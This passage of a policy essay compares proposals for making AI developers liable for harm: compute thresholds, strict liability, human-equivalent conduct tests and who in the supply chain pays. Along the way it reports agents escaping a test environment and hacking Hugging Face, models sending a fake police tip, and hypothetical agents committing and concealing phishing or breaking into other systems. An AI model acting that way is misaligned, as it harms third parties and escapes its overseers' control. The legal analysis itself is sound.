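Hacker's dividing line was whether a system should ever cause harm. A driverless car or a medical AI tool should harm nobody if it works properly, so he would make the company pay whenever it does, up to a cap. A system that scores loan or job applicants unavoidably harms some people even when it works perfectly, because it turns them down. Under strict liability, a bank would have to compensate everyone it was right to refuse. For these systems, Hacker would have courts presume a defect and let the company rebut the presumption,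 for example with information about its training data and fairness tests. He suggested a rough test: whether more than 20% of a system's outputs would cause damage even if its predictions were perfect. (The sentence that gives this figure appears to attach it to the wrong category.)

Aguirre's rule needs a similar distinction, because "any harm" could include the loss to a job applicant whom an AI agent correctly rejects. A legislature could limit the rule to losses that tort law already recognizes. The ARCH Act avoids the problem by listing the kinds of harm that count.

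Hacker's focus on uses makes sense when a person chooses the use. It fits autonomous agents less well, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

Neither proposal became law. The European Commission dropped the directive on AI liability in 2025. However, EU regulation still uses the figure of 10²³, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The EU's AI Act imposes basic documentation and copyright duties from that level and much heavier duties from 10²⁵.

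In June 2024, the Future of Life Institute (2024) narrowed its earlier position, recommending to US lawmakers that strict liability apply only to the most advanced general-purpose systems. For a less capable tier, courts would presume negligence unless the developer proved otherwise. Aguirre's essay followed in 2025, and the ARCH Act in 2026.

| Proposal | Systems under strict liability | Must the system be autonomous? | Minimum harm |
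|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez, 2023 | General-purpose AI above 10²³ operations | No | None |
| Hacker, 2023 | AI in high-risk uses that should never cause harm | No | None |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Highly autonomous, general and capable AI | Yes | None |
| ARCH Act, 2026 | General models from developers that have exceeded 10²⁶ operations | No | 100 deaths, 500 injuries, disrupted infrastructure or over $1bn in property damage |

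### A chatbot that a customer turns into an agent

Suppose a developer sells a highly capable general model that only answers questions. A customer writes software that feeds each answer back to the model as a new instruction and lets it run commands on a computer. The model now works as an agent and causes damage.

Aguirre anticipated this by counting a model as passive only if it would remain very limited in its ability to act even after modest modification. The developer in the example would therefore probably be strictly liable, even though it never built an agent. That seems reasonable, since the developer supplied the abilities that made the agent dangerous and could have foreseen what customers would do with them.

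But this leaves little room for passive systems to escape strict liability. Software that turns a chatbot into an agent is easy to write, and a model that matches experts across many fields will usually work well inside it. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, even though programmers were already using it in such software in 2023, so presumably a model counts as strongly autonomous only if the resulting agent is competent. Today's best models would meet that test. Aguirre's rule may therefore apply to nearly all highly capable general models, in which case its main difference from the ARCH Act is that it has no minimum harm.

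The ARCH Act avoids any argument over what counts as a modest modification. If the agent caused a catastrophe, the model's developer would be strictly liable and the customer normally would not. But a developer gains nothing under the Act by building a passive tool instead of an agent, a choice Aguirre wanted liability to encourage.

### Small models and narrow ones

A computing threshold lets a developer determine from its own records, before release, whether the law applies. Outsiders are less certain because many developers do not publish how much computing power they use, and a claimant might need a court order to find out. CSIS reported that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The Future of Life Institute names Meta as an example of a company that the ARCH Act would cover, but no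 Meta model was among the three.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The count of three in May 2026 suggests slower growth or less disclosure. If the projection holds in the long run, a rule meant for a handful of companies could cover many ordinary ones unless legislators keep raising the threshold.

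The more serious problem is that small models can be dangerous too. They can be made capable by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a start-up uses 10²⁴ operations to distil a model that took another company 3 × 10²⁶ to train. Aguirre would add the two figures, so the start-up could not claim that its model used little computing power. But his method would be hard to apply in full, because it also counts the computing power behind any other AI-generated training data, unless a person has significantly changed it. A developer that trains on web pages cannot know which chatbots wrote them.

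Under the ARCH Act, the start-up would escape strict liability because it has never done a large enough training run. The company that trained the original model might have to pay instead, since Tsalidis treats a model's developer as partly responsible for models distilled from it. The bill does not require the company to have agreed to the distillation, so the company could be liable for a copy that somebody made without permission, unless a court found its contribution too remote.

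The institute's summary describes the computing threshold as a test of the model rather than the developer. On that reading, the Act would cover neither the distilled model nor a small model that OpenAI trained from scratch. Under the bill's own wording, however, a developer that has crossed the threshold can be liable even for its small models.

An early version of the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, covered distilled models, but legislators later removed the clause. CSIS notes that singling out distillation would have missed small, powerful models made by other methods. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes several of these methods, such as giving a model extra computing power while it works on an answer. Aguirre would count that computing power as well as the power used in training, which is all that existing legal thresholds count.

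Aguirre's rule would impose only fault-based liability on the developer of a model that gives expert help with altering viruses and does nothing else, because such a model is narrow. Aguirre suggests in a footnote that such a system should probably face stricter regulation, but he does not extend strict liability to it.

The ARCH Act excludes models designed and deployed exclusively for one well-defined task in a constrained setting. A virology model that reads research papers and plans experiments might not fit that description. If it doesn't, a company that had also trained a giant chatbot would be strictly liable for an epidemic the model helped to cause, while a biotech firm with an identical model would not. It is hard to see why the victims' rights should depend on the developer's other products. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar concern in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a California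 AI safety bill aimed at the largest models. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous".

The EU's AI Act lets officials impose its heaviest duties on particular models below the usual threshold. A liability statute could also let officials designate models below its threshold, but developers would need to know about the designation before the harm occurred, so officials would have to spot the danger in time.

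### Ninety-nine deaths and one hundred

Suppose a general-purpose model gives hospitals the wrong drug doses and 99 patients die. Under the ARCH Act, their families would have to prove negligence or a defect. If one more patient died within the same twelve months, all 100 families could claim without proving either. With awards of $10 million each, that last death would cost a careful developer $1 billion. Lawyers would have a strong reason to dispute whether the drug or an existing illness killed that patient.

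The bill counts each kind of harm separately. A disaster with 99 deaths, 499 serious injuries and $900 million in property damage would meet none of the thresholds unless it also disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill says that disruption must be "significant" but gives no figure, so lawyers could argue about whether a few hours without water in one town was enough.

A lower threshold would still have the same problem. Several American AI safety laws use a threshold of 50 deaths, as does Anthropic's draft federal bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. But the state laws use it to define the risks that developers must plan for, and a plan to prevent 100 deaths would look much like a plan to prevent 50. The exact number matters more in a liability statute, where it can determine whether a victim's family receives any compensation.

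One advantage of the harm threshold is that courts can count deaths more easily than they can measure autonomy. Another is that developers know the strict rule will not apply to everyday mistakes, which also makes the bill easier to defend against the objection that it would discourage useful products. But the threshold excludes small and medium-sized harms from strict liability, and these are the cases where the cost of proving fault is most likely to stop victims from suing. Developers also cannot tell at release whether the strict rule will ever apply, since that depends on how much harm follows.

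Legislators could make the threshold less abrupt by presuming negligence for smaller harms, as the institute's 2024 recommendations proposed for less capable systems. The 99 families would then win unless the developer could show that it had been careful.

### Many separate deaths linked to one chatbot

The twelve-month count matters most for harms that happen one at a time. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in its summary of the companion bill, mentions a model that leads a child to suicide. One such death is far below the ARCH Act's threshold, but the Act adds up deaths from all of a developer's models over twelve months, so 100 separate suicides would count as a catastrophe. The deaths would not all have to happen in the state that passed the law, as long as one victim lived there or people there could use the model.

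This closes an obvious gap, but it makes the threshold depend on how many people use a system as well as how dangerous it is. For a chatbot with 500 million users, 100 deaths a year is one death per 5 million users. A rival with 1 million users could cause 50 deaths a year, or one per 20,000 users, without reaching the threshold, even though it would be 250 times as dangerous to each user.

A family relying on the Act would also have to prove that the chatbot caused their relative's death and at least 99 others, and the causes of a suicide are often hard to establish. A family could hardly do this alone, though a class action or a state attorney general might, perhaps years after the first death. Until then, the family would have to rely on negligence or product liability.

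Under Aguirre's rule, if a chatbot is general and highly capable, and a customer could easily turn it into an agent, its developer could be strictly liable for even a single suicide that followed an ordinary conversation, although the model's capacity to act on its own played no part in the death. US courts usually limit strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. If a truck carrying dynamite runs over a pedestrian, for example, the pedestrian's family has to prove negligence, because the explosives had nothing to do with the accident. Unless the statute said otherwise, a court could apply the same limit to Aguirre's rule, and the chatbot user's family would have to prove fault.

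## Liability triggered by what the AI system does

Other proposals make liability depend mainly on what the AI system did. A court asks whether a person who acted the same way would have committed a tort or a crime. If so, the developer pays the victim, no matter how carefully it built the system.

At a Senate hearing in late September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published reports on OpenAI's runaway agents. The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026).

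No such indictment is likely under current law. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant meant to enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to do so. Leonard Bailey, who once headed a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to that statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees because he thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly claim surprise. But a company can know that agents sometimes hack without knowing that one is about to enter a particular computer, so his argument seems better suited to proving carelessness than intent. On damages, Weil similarly warned that existing law may leave nobody to pay when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026,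 *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

### Employees and AI agents

Employers are already liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, under a rule called *respondeat superior*. If a delivery driver runs a red light on the job and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can collect from the delivery company without showing that it hired, trained or supervised the driver badly. The company's liability is strict, but it depends on the driver having been careless, so if the driver was careful, neither of them owes anything. The human-equivalent conduct test has the same structure, with the developer in the company's place and the AI system in the driver's.

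*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that a principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, may be liable even when the agent departs from instructions. A court can find that this relationship existed if the principal could have controlled the agent, even if it never did. Under a rule like this, OpenAI could not escape liability merely because nobody told its agents to leave the test environment.

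However, an employer is liable only for acts within the scope of the job. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites the traditional exclusions, which cover conduct that differs in kind from the authorized work, occurs far outside its time and place, or has too little purpose of serving the employer. The July agents did the kind of work OpenAI had given them, hacking, and pursued the goal OpenAI had set. But they did it far outside the permitted place, and a court could decide either way. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) adds that an employer may lack the necessary control over a system whose actions are autonomous and hard to foresee. A statute can drop the requirements of scope and control.

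The comparison with an employer is weaker when a developer sells its model. The customer gives the instructions, so it is more like the employer, and the developer is more like a school that trained the worker. Schools are not liable for their graduates' crimes. But a human worker can be fired, sued or jailed, while an AI system has no money or career to lose. If the customer was blameless, the developer is usually the only other party that both profited from the system and could have made it safer.

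### The Rhode Island bills

The most detailed version of the test is in Rhode Island bill S0358, which Weil helped to design and which Senator Victoria Gu and eight colleagues introduced in February 2025. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes an agent whose user asks it to start a profitable internet business. The agent works out that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this so well that a careful user would not notice. The user has done nothing wrong. To recover from the developer under existing law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the thefts, which may be impossible.

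The bill would remove that burden. Its House companion, H 5224 (Rhode Island General Assembly, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, 2025), would require the victims to prove that the model caused them actual harm and that its conduct would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done the same. They would also have to prove that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. Every kind of tort and crime counts except defamation, and the harm can be of any size.

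The 2025 bill covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, certain expensive adaptations of them, and copies with smaller changes. It also protects only people who were not using the model. Weil's reason is that dissatisfied users can demand compensation or move to a competitor, while outsiders have no such leverage. That is reasonable for a chatbot that wastes its users' time, but switching providers does little for a user whom the system has already seriously injured.

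Gu said the bill dealt only with accidental harms, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) objected that a model's original developer has little or no knowledge of how a deployer uses it and little control over that use. The bill partly meets this objection, since the developer would not be strictly liable for conduct that the deployer had modified the model to produce or should have foreseen. The developer would still pay for accidents that neither company could foresee, which is the purpose of the bill. A committee held the bill, S0358, for further study in March 2025, and it died that June, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025).

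Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues tried again in February 2026 with H 8052, a broader bill under the same title. Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) has no computing threshold and protects users as well as outsiders. It also changes the condition about users and intermediaries, so that the developer is liable unless one of them intended the conduct or caused it through negligence.

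That change fixes a weakness in the 2025 wording. The more often agents break into computers, the easier it becomes to argue that any user could have anticipated a break-in, which would let the developer escape strict liability. Under the 2026 wording, a user who knew of a small risk and took sensible precautions would not be negligent, so the developer would still be liable. A committee held this bill for further study too, on 26 March 2026, the last action that BillTrack50 (2026) lists.

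Both versions would work oddly for Hugging Face, because OpenAI was both the user and the developer. If OpenAI's staff should have anticipated the escape after the alert of 5 July, the 2025 rule would not apply, and Hugging Face would have to prove negligence, using the alert as evidence. If the staff could not have anticipated it, strict liability would apply. It would make sense for Hugging Face to make both claims, and it would have a good chance of winning one.

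### Proposals in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

The definition of harm matters in a rule like this. An agent that helps one shop cut its prices harms the shop next door, but competition is not a tort. The human-equivalent conduct test excludes such losses because a person who did the same would owe nothing. A statute that made developers pay for any harm to third parties would need a separate exception for them.

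The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make the operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). But Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which is a fault requirement. OpenAI could reply that an isolated test environment was a reasonable limit, and the two sides would again be arguing about what a careful laboratory would have done.

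The bill is therefore narrower than Hawley's promise to make companies liable for whatever their bots do. His call for new AI rules still put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). There is good reason to require fault in a bill with criminal penalties, because making a careful company pay for damage is easier to defend than convicting it of a crime.

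| Proposal | Who could claim | Acts that count | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island S0358 and H 5224, 2025 | People not using the model | Any tort or crime except defamation, if the user and intermediaries could not have anticipated it | S0358 died in June 2025 |
| Rhode Island H 8052, 2026 | Anyone injured | The same, if the user and intermediaries were not negligent | Held in committee, March 2026 |
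| CLAIM Act | Third parties | Harm by AI agents | Draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Victims of hacking | Hacking, if the developer failed to set reasonable limits | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |

### The defence that the AI acted on its own

California has passed a more modest law, AB 316, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they aren't liable for harm because the system acted independently. The California State Assembly noted in an analysis that AI systems can act in novel and unpredictable ways. In another analysis, the California Legislature warned that a company might make this argument if its system misdiagnosed a patient or defamed somebody.

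AB 316 does not give victims a new claim, and it leaves every other defence in place. A developer can still argue that it was careful, that somebody else was partly to blame, or that an independent event broke the chain of causation, as when a hospital switches off the alarm that would have caught a wrong dose. The developer can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. This argument comes close to saying that the AI acted on its own, so the law may change lawyers' wording more than the outcome of cases. Its principle has wide support, though. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Stanford white paper that also concludes that a system's autonomy should not by itself leave a gap in responsibility.

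Section 4 of Tsalidis's ARCH Act would also stop developers from arguing that a model acted unexpectedly, contrary to its design, or with an intelligence or intent of its own. Because the Act imposes strict liability, a developer would mostly have to dispute causation or the size of the harm. The section also declares that an AI model is not a legal person and cannot own property or be a party to a lawsuit, which prevents a developer from shifting the blame to an entity with no money. That declaration would apply throughout the state's law, but the ban on these defences would cover only claims under the Act, which require a catastrophe.

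### Strange mistakes and superhuman drivers

AI systems sometimes make mistakes that no human would. Suppose an AI agent driving a forklift mistakes a visitor's reflective jacket for a gap between two shelves and drives into the visitor. A person who drove into a plainly visible visitor would be negligent, so the developer would pay damages. This comparison applies even though a person would never confuse a jacket with a gap, because negligence law judges what somebody did, not how natural the error was. Victims should find it easier to establish a claim when the mistake is more bizarre.

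The harder case is a system that behaves better than a human and still hurts people. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year, 600 of them through negligence. AI drivers replace them and injure 200, 50 of them by driving in a way that would be negligent for a human. Under the human-equivalent conduct test, the developer pays those 50 people. The other 150 bear their own losses, as victims of careful human drivers do now. If the developer had to pay all 200, it might hesitate to deploy a system that prevents 800 injuries a year.

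But the test gives the developer no reason to help the other 150. Say an average injury costs $100,000, and a $5 million update would prevent 100 of those 150 injuries each year because software can react faster than any person. The update would save the public $10 million a year but save the developer nothing in damages. Under strict liability for every injury, it would pay for itself in six months. The human-equivalent conduct test gives developers an incentive to match a careful human but none to do better, which is a serious limitation for systems whose main attraction is that they can outperform people.

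Courts could reduce this problem. Negligence law already expects people with special skills to use them, so a judge might consider what a careful driver with the AI's reaction time would have done. The Rhode Island bills make that harder, because they excuse a developer whose system met the standard for humans who do the same job. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers holding agents built for one field to a higher standard than general-purpose agents working in it. But it warns that large developers might then leave specialized agents to companies with fewer resources, whose products would be less safe.

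TechNet (2026), a trade group for American technology companies, told Rhode Island legislators that no human standard of care covers everything a general-purpose model can do. But a court would need only the standard for the task in question, such as driving a van or checking a drug dose, and lawyers regularly argue about such standards. The objection is stronger for tasks that people do not perform.

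TechNet also argued that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety. This seems backwards, because a developer that must pay for its system's wrongs saves money by preventing them.

Its complaint about the bills' other defence is better. Developers would escape liability for a "capabilities failure", meaning that the model performed worse than its user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a human. TechNet thinks courts would struggle to draw that line. In the 2025 bill the defence hardly matters, because a victim already has to prove that the conduct would be wrongful in a human. In the 2026 bill, however, both defences also block claims under existing law. If a developer carelessly skipped a cheap safety update, but its cars still drove as well as a careful human, an injured pedestrian could lose a negligence claim that is available today. (The 2026 defences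 also refer to a "covered model", a term that the bill no longer defines.)

### Intent without a mind

Many torts and crimes, such as fraud, depend on what the wrongdoer knew or wanted. Stanciuc mentions an incident in which Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to the police during testing. If the police had arrested somebody because of it, that person might have had to show that the sender knew the tip was false, but many people doubt that an AI system can know anything in the legal sense.

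The Rhode Island bills avoid this problem with a presumption. If the jury found that a person who sent the same tip in similar circumstances would probably have known it was false, the court would presume that the AI knew too, unless the developer persuaded the jury otherwise. Arguing that software has no mind would not rebut the presumption, but the developer could point to the system's records, which might show that the model had copied the accusation from a document it had no reason to doubt, or had treated the police address as part of a simulation.

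TechNet calls the presumption an unworkable legal fiction. It is a fiction, but a limited one, because it decides only who pays damages, not who goes to prison. Courts also routinely infer people's intentions from their behaviour, but that inference relies on experience with people. Somebody who gives the police a detailed false story is usually lying, whereas a language model can produce one through an ordinary error. Juries may therefore mistake a malfunction for fraud. The Rhode Island bills exclude defamation, which keeps out many cases in which a chatbot invents something about a person.

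### Duties that AI does not have

A more basic objection is that an AI system cannot commit a tort. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) points out that the law imposes duties on persons, so an AI agent has no more duty to obey it than a cow does. An employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort. If the AI agent had no duty to breach, it committed no tort, and the company is not liable.

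This is an obstacle for a victim who asks a court to extend the employer rule to AI without new legislation, but not for a statute like Rhode Island's, which requires the developer to pay and uses an imaginary human only to define when it must. O'Keefe calls this the fictive approach. He would rather give AI agents actual legal duties, though not necessarily rights, in at least some cases.

His main reason is that AI agents may soon do things that no human could, such as copying themselves, delegating work to the copies or dealing with hundreds of people at once. Suppose 50,000 copies of an agent manage heating in 50,000 homes. When electricity becomes cheap, they all switch the heating on in the same second, the local grid fails, and a patient on a home ventilator dies. A person who turned on the heating would have done nothing wrong. Even 50,000 people who did so would not be liable unless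 they had planned it together, and copies of one model can act simultaneously without any plan. The patient's family would have a stronger case if the court treated all the copies as one person, who should have foreseen the overload. The Rhode Island bills do not settle whether courts should treat them that way.

### Where the two triggers disagree

The heating case shows the advantage of a trigger based on the kind of system. If the agents were general and capable enough, Aguirre's rule would make their developer pay for the patient's death even if no copy did anything wrong. The ARCH Act might also apply if the power cut significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

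The proposals differ even more on deliberate misuse. If a terrorist uses a model's advice to build a weapon that kills 200 people, the ARCH Act makes the developer strictly liable, but the Rhode Island bills do not, because the user intended the harm. If a state relied only on the human-equivalent conduct test, victims of misuse would have to prove negligence or a defect, and developers would have no new reason to strengthen the safeguards that stop terrorists from getting such advice.

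The human-equivalent conduct test has an advantage for everyday wrongs. The phishing agent's victims would get nothing under the ARCH Act unless the thefts amounted to a catastrophe. Under Aguirre's rule, they would first have to show that the agent was general, capable and autonomous enough. Under the 2026 Rhode Island bill, they would have to show that the agent stole their identities and that its user was not to blame. The parties would still dispute whether there was wrongdoing, but jurors understand theft much better than they understand AI training, and the best evidence would be the record of what the agent did.

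*How to Count AIs* objects that holding a person liable for an AI agent's actions deters nothing if that person had no practical way to prevent the harm. Users often have no such way, but a developer can still delay the release or decide not to build the system.

A state could pass both kinds of rule, using the human-equivalent conduct test for ordinary wrongs and the ARCH Act for catastrophes. The ARCH Act preserves claims under other laws, so it could easily coexist with the 2025 Rhode Island bill. But the 2026 bill's defences override liability under existing statutes, so if the ARCH Act were already in force, a developer could try to avoid paying damages for a catastrophe by proving that its system had behaved as well as a careful human.

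## Which companies and people bear the liability

Lawmakers also have to decide who pays, and most AI systems pass through several companies before they could cause harm. Suppose a developer trains a general model, and a software firm fine-tunes it (trains it further) to manage freight. A cloud company runs the model on its servers, a port uses it to schedule trucks, and a dispatcher types in the day's tasks. The model then breaks into a neighbouring terminal's booking system to clear a queue, and the terminal loses $3 million.

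### The cheapest avoider and channelling

One approach places liability on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Economists call this party the cheapest cost avoider, a term from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Suppose 400 companies use agents built on the same model. For $5 million, the developer could retrain the model to ask a person before it enters another organization's systems. Each of the 400 could instead add its own approval step for $100,000, or $40 million in all. If the two precautions work equally well, the developer should pay for break-ins, because it can prevent them for an eighth of the cost.

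But if the agent got in with an administrator's password that the port had needlessly given it, the port becomes the cheapest avoider, because it could have withheld the password at no cost and the developer had no way of knowing about it. The cheapest avoider could also be the software firm, if the fine-tuning weakened the model's safeguards, the cloud company, if it ignored a warning about strange traffic, or the dispatcher, if the instruction was to clear the queue by any means.

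To decide in every case who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, a court would have to compare precautions and their costs, much as it does in a negligence trial. Lawmakers can avoid this by deciding in advance which kind of company is usually best placed to prevent harm, and accepting that they will sometimes be wrong.

Channelling places all the liability on one party, even if others contributed to the harm. Nuclear law places it on the operator of the power plant. Victims know whom to sue, and only one company has to insure against the risk. That company can still influence the others by charging more for risky uses, turning customers away or writing safety conditions into its contracts. But the others no longer pay for their own carelessness unless a contract or another law makes them.

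### Three proposals applied to the chain

Under Aguirre's proposal, companies that create, provide or host a highly autonomous, general and capable model would be strictly liable, but its end users would not. In the port example, the developer and the cloud company would be strictly liable, and the software firm probably would be too. The port is harder to classify. Aguirre's rule covers operating the agent, which the port does, but the port also resembles an end user because it doesn't supply the agent to anyone else.

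The ARCH Act channels liability to frontier developers, those that have crossed its computing threshold. Tsalidis exempts deployers, cloud companies, distributors, toolmakers and end users, unless they are under the same day-to-day management as the developer. Fine-tuners are also exempt unless they are frontier developers themselves. A small firm could therefore fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, sell the result and face no strict liability for any catastrophe that resulted. But the exemption applies only to claims under the Act, so victims could still sue the firm for negligence.

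The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 Senate bill by Durbin and Hawley, starts from product liability. The claimant generally has to prove that the developer was careless or that the system was defective. Anyone who fine-tunes a system probably counts as a developer, because the bill treats fine-tuning as part of design. A deployer is liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modifies the system, or if it causes the harm by deliberately misusing the system contrary to its intended use. A substantial modification is a deliberate change to the system's purpose or function that the developer neither authorized nor could reasonably have anticipated.

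The port did neither, since it used a freight system to manage freight. The neighbouring terminal could still sue it for negligence under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

Durbin and Hawley would make the deployer liable if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer. This would give deployers a reason to avoid developers that might go bankrupt or be hard to sue. But a clinic that bought its software from a reputable start-up could owe damages for a defect it had no means of finding if the start-up later went bankrupt.

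| Party | Aguirre | ARCH Act (catastrophes only) | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Strict liability | Strict liability if it has exceeded 10²⁶ operations | Liable for carelessness or a defect |
| Fine-tuner | Probably strict liability | Exempt unless a frontier developer | Probably the same as the base developer |
| Cloud host | Strict liability if it hosts the model | Exempt | Unclear |
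| Deployer | Strict liability if it provides the system to others | Exempt | Liable for substantial modification or deliberate misuse, or in place of an absent developer |
| User | Exempt | Exempt | Same as a deployer |

### Whether deployers should be exempt

The main argument for exempting deployers is that they have little control over the model. The Future of Life Institute points out in its summary of the companion bill that developers choose the design, training data, tests and safety mechanisms, while deployers can do little to test or repair what they buy. Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, written for the Legal Priorities Project research group, adds that victims may first sue the companies closest to an accident, which are often small firms with little power to prevent the harm. If they bear most of the cost, large developers have less reason to make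 their models safer, and smaller firms struggle to compete.

Developers could otherwise use contracts to undo an exemption, so the ARCH Act voids any term that makes someone else reimburse a frontier developer for liability under the Act. It also overrides contracts that force victims into arbitration or limit what they can claim. Arnold would also restrict reimbursement clauses, because the developer of a model in high demand can dictate contract terms. Arnold would still let developers volunteer to cover their users' losses.

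The ARCH Act's ban on reimbursement clauses may have gaps. It makes these clauses unenforceable in the courts of the state that passes it, so a developer might try to enforce one elsewhere. A developer could also require customers to buy insurance that covers the developer, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as a reimbursement clause.

The argument against the exemption is that deployers choose the agent's task, its permissions and how closely people supervise it. Suppose two electricity companies use the same model to control their grids. One has an engineer approve every switching command. The other lets the agent act alone, which saves $600,000 a year in salaries, and the agent blacks out a region. Under the ARCH Act, the model's developer would be strictly liable for the blackout and the electricity company would not, even though the company chose to remove the engineer.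 The exemption also has no size limit, so it covers large electricity companies as well as the small firms that Arnold wants to protect.

Other American proposals put some responsibility on both developers and those who use or deploy their systems. According to Roll Call, Hawley said his bill on AI hacking would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act, which would give both developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm.

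Supporters of the exemption can reply that the second electricity company would still be liable for negligence. A judge does not need to understand AI training to see that dangerous commands should require an engineer's approval. Holding the developer strictly liable and the deployer liable for negligence would, in principle, give both a reason to be careful.

In practice, though, a careless deployer may pay nothing. Victims who can collect everything from a rich developer without proving fault have little reason to spend money on a negligence claim against the deployer. The developer has a strong reason to pursue the deployer, but the ARCH Act stops it from recovering the money by contract, and the clause that lets a developer share the cost mentions only other developers. Lawmakers could fix this by voiding only the contracts that make careful deployers pay, and letting developers recover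 from careless ones.

### Executives and directors

Aguirre would also make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. He argues that lawsuits against AI companies will take years and probably end in fines too small to matter. People who could lose their own savings or go to prison may think harder before they approve a release.

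Personal liability would do little to compensate victims of a large disaster. An executive worth $50 million could pay 2.5% of a $2 billion award. Claimants would also have to prove a serious failure by a particular person, which brings back the problem that the evidence is inside the company. But victims could claim compensation from the company without waiting for that proof, because the company would already be strictly liable.

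The ARCH Act has no section on executives, but its definition of a frontier developer includes any person who controls the company through day-to-day authority over the development, training, evaluation or release of its models. It excludes passive investors and board members without such authority. Read literally, the definition could make a chief executive who runs model development strictly liable for an entire catastrophe, even at a careful company. That would be harsher on executives and more lenient on directors than Aguirre's rule. Tsalidis may have been thinking mainly of parent companies, and a legislature that adopts the bill should make clear whether the definition covers individuals.

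### Proving what the model added

Even under strict liability, the claimant must prove that the model caused the harm. Computer records may prove this when an agent does the damage itself, as happened at Hugging Face, but it is much harder to trace harm to a model's advice.

Suppose a terrorist releases a pathogen and kills 200 people. Investigators find that he relied on published papers, a public genetic database, skills from a university laboratory course and 60 exchanges with a chatbot. The chatbot's developer admits the exchanges took place but argues that the attack would have succeeded without them. In most cases the families have to show that the attack probably would have failed without the chatbot's help.

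If experts put the terrorist's chance of success at 5% with public sources alone and 8% with the model's help, five of every eight successful attacks with the model would have succeeded anyway. The probability that the model made the difference is therefore three in eight, or 37.5%, and the families lose. On this reasoning, they can win only if the model more than doubled the chance of success.

This leaves the developer with too little reason to be careful. If each death leads to an award of $10 million, the attack causes $2 billion in harm. The model raised the chance of success by 3 percentage points, which added $60 million in expected harm, yet its developer pays nothing.

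A court could instead award the families 37.5% of their losses, or $750 million. The developer would face an 8% chance of paying that sum, so its expected payment would be $60 million, equal to the expected harm it added. Such an award resembles the lost-chance damages that Herbosch would borrow from medical cases. The ARCH Act does not provide for partial awards like this.

However, nobody would know the real percentages. Researchers can compare volunteers who plan an attack with a model's help to volunteers who have only the internet, but they can't let either group build the weapon, and a determined terrorist may be very different from the volunteers. The developer's logs can't be used to establish what the terrorist would have found elsewhere, because they only record what the model told him.

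The developer could also argue that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answers. If courts accepted this, every developer could escape liability by pointing to the others. Lawmakers could bar this argument. They could also require the developer to disprove causation once the families show that its model gave substantial help, although that would sometimes make a company pay for an attack that would have happened anyway.

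### When a criminal uses the model

Even if the model clearly made the difference, the developer could argue that the terrorist's crime broke the chain of causation. Arnold warned in 2023 that courts might treat a criminal's deliberate acts, or alterations to a model, as intervening causes that relieve the developer of liability. The victims would then have a claim only against the criminal, who probably could not pay.

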